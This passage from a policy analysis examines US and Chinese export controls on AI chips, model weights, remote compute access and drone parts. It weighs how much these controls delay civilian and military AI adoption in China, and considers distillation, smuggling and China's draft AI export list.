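McFaul and Bresnick concede that the tenders can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips. At the 2023–24 rate of about 4,500 AI-related requests a year, the PLA would have published about 15,000 by April 2026. Even 900 requests for American hardware would be only 6% of that total. Probasco and colleagues also conclude that looser controls would help the PLA. Both studies are persuasive on this point, but neither estimates how many months the PLA would gain.

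### Distillation without chips

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the civilian delay even if no additional chips are imported. Researchers still need chips and a reasonably capable model to start with, and they have to wait for access to the stronger model, but they avoid much of the work of discovering good answers themselves. If a chip control adds six months to the civilian delay and distillation removes four, the control's net effect is a delay of two months. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers "reportedly distilled" American models, but they don't examine how much this helped.

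American export law was not written to address distillation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that regulators have traditionally held that a company isn't exporting software if foreigners can use it on American servers but can't download it. By that reasoning, a company isn't exporting its chatbot when the chatbot answers a question from Beijing.

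The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 stopped anyone from distilling them, but only for 19 days, and it also cut off ordinary customers.

### American rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main American export controls on AI. It has changed them often, and some rules that companies prepared for never applied in practice.

| Measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
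|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips sold to China | October 2022 | In force, with many changes |
| Control on the weights of advanced closed models | January 2025 | Never enforced, and removed in November 2026 |
| Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | January 2026 | In force |
| Limits on remote use of chips by Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force, with time for existing data centres to get licences |
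| AI OVERWATCH Act and other chip bills | – | Pending in Congress |

**Model weights.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on model weights, in its last days. The control covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

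Full enforcement of the export control on closed model weights would not have prevented the known Chinese military uses of language models. The researchers who built ChatBIT used open weights from Meta, and DeepSeek publishes its own. The control might have stopped an American company from storing a closed model's weights in a poorly protected data centre abroad, where spies could steal them.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter can ship to China at most half as many chips of a given model as it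 ships for use in the United States. It must also certify that the sale doesn't break the rules on military users, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

These checks can keep an H200 away from a PLA laboratory, but they don't cover what happens to a model after training. Alibaba could buy the chips legally, use them to train a new Qwen model and publish the weights. A PLA unit could then download the model without breaking any condition of the chip licence.

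The policy had led to few shipments by July 2026. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. More Chinese buyers had licences by then, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, attributes the lack of deliveries partly to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, so shipments may have risen since July.

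From 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

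According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

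The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could provide roughly 760 of them before reaching the limit. That is far too few to train a frontier model quickly, but almost 50 times the number the PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing Chinese AI companies than to stopping a small military project.

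Congress may tighten export controls further. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act. As introduced in the House, the act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block major arms sales. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales. Committee members want the bills included in the final defence package.

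### Why chips are easier to control than software

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on some of the world's most sophisticated factories and equipment. Officials can watch those companies and count the chips they ship. Each chip can also be in only one place, so a chip in Shanghai is not available in Texas.

Software is harder to control than chips because copying it costs almost nothing. If smugglers bring in 5% of the chips that a country's companies want, the companies still lack the other 95%, so an imperfect chip control can still cause a long delay. A control on a model's weights fails after one leak, because everyone who downloads the leaked weights has the whole model.

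Some chips are smuggled past export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Smuggling matters most if it supplies the large AI companies, which need enough chips to train new models. A few dozen smuggled chips could support a PLA laboratory, but they would hardly change the civilian delay.

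Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers now have a guaranteed market for hardware that customers might otherwise reject as slower than Nvidia's. If Huawei eventually supplies enough good chips, American controls will stop adding to China's lag in civilian AI. Selling H200s to China might reduce demand for Huawei's chips, but it would help Chinese companies train better models in the meantime. The sales would be worthwhile for the United States only if dependence on Nvidia eventually slowed China by more than the extra chips had helped it.

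### China's controls on drone parts

China uses export controls too, and its position in small drones resembles America's in advanced chips. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for some drones and for parts such as certain engines, infrared cameras and radios. It also forbids exporters to supply civilian drones to buyers they know will use them for military purposes.

Despite these controls, Ukraine nearly tripled its drone output the following year and imported hundreds of thousands of light drones from China. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras in small drones have civilian uses, and a customs officer can't easily tell whether a box of motors will end up in racing drones or weapons. The parts are also cheap and come from many factories, so middlemen can replace a blocked shipment without much trouble.

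Cutting off a single company was more effective. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, after the company sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone while it looked for new suppliers. Unlike a Ukrainian workshop buying through middlemen, Skydio was a well-known company with a supplier that Beijing could identify.

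American dependence on Chinese parts has also slowed the Pentagon's own purchases, including deliveries for its Drone Dominance program. The US ban on Chinese components caused much of the parts shortage behind these delays, but the ban is meant to prevent a worse shortage in a war with China, when Beijing could cut off supplies altogether.

In the two-term sum, controls on drone parts have almost the opposite effect to controls on chips. Any competent workshop can build an FPV drone from public designs, so the civilian delay is close to zero. A shortage of motors and batteries lengthens the migration lag, because it leaves an army with enough parts to test a hundred drones but not enough to equip its units with a million. The United States could design better drones and still take years to put them into routine use if it can't replace Chinese parts.

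### China's draft list of AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence and of large models trained on important sensitive national data. A separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

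AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not those that only let foreigners use one through an API. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. The American control on model weights left out open models too, so neither government tried to recall software that anyone could already have copied.

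Under the exemption, the list would do little to keep Chinese civilian models out of foreign armies. A military without strong AI companies at home could still download Qwen or DeepSeek, which keeps its civilian delay to a few months. That delay could grow sharply if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing new models, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The Pentagon would be affected much less, since it already buys closed models from American companies.
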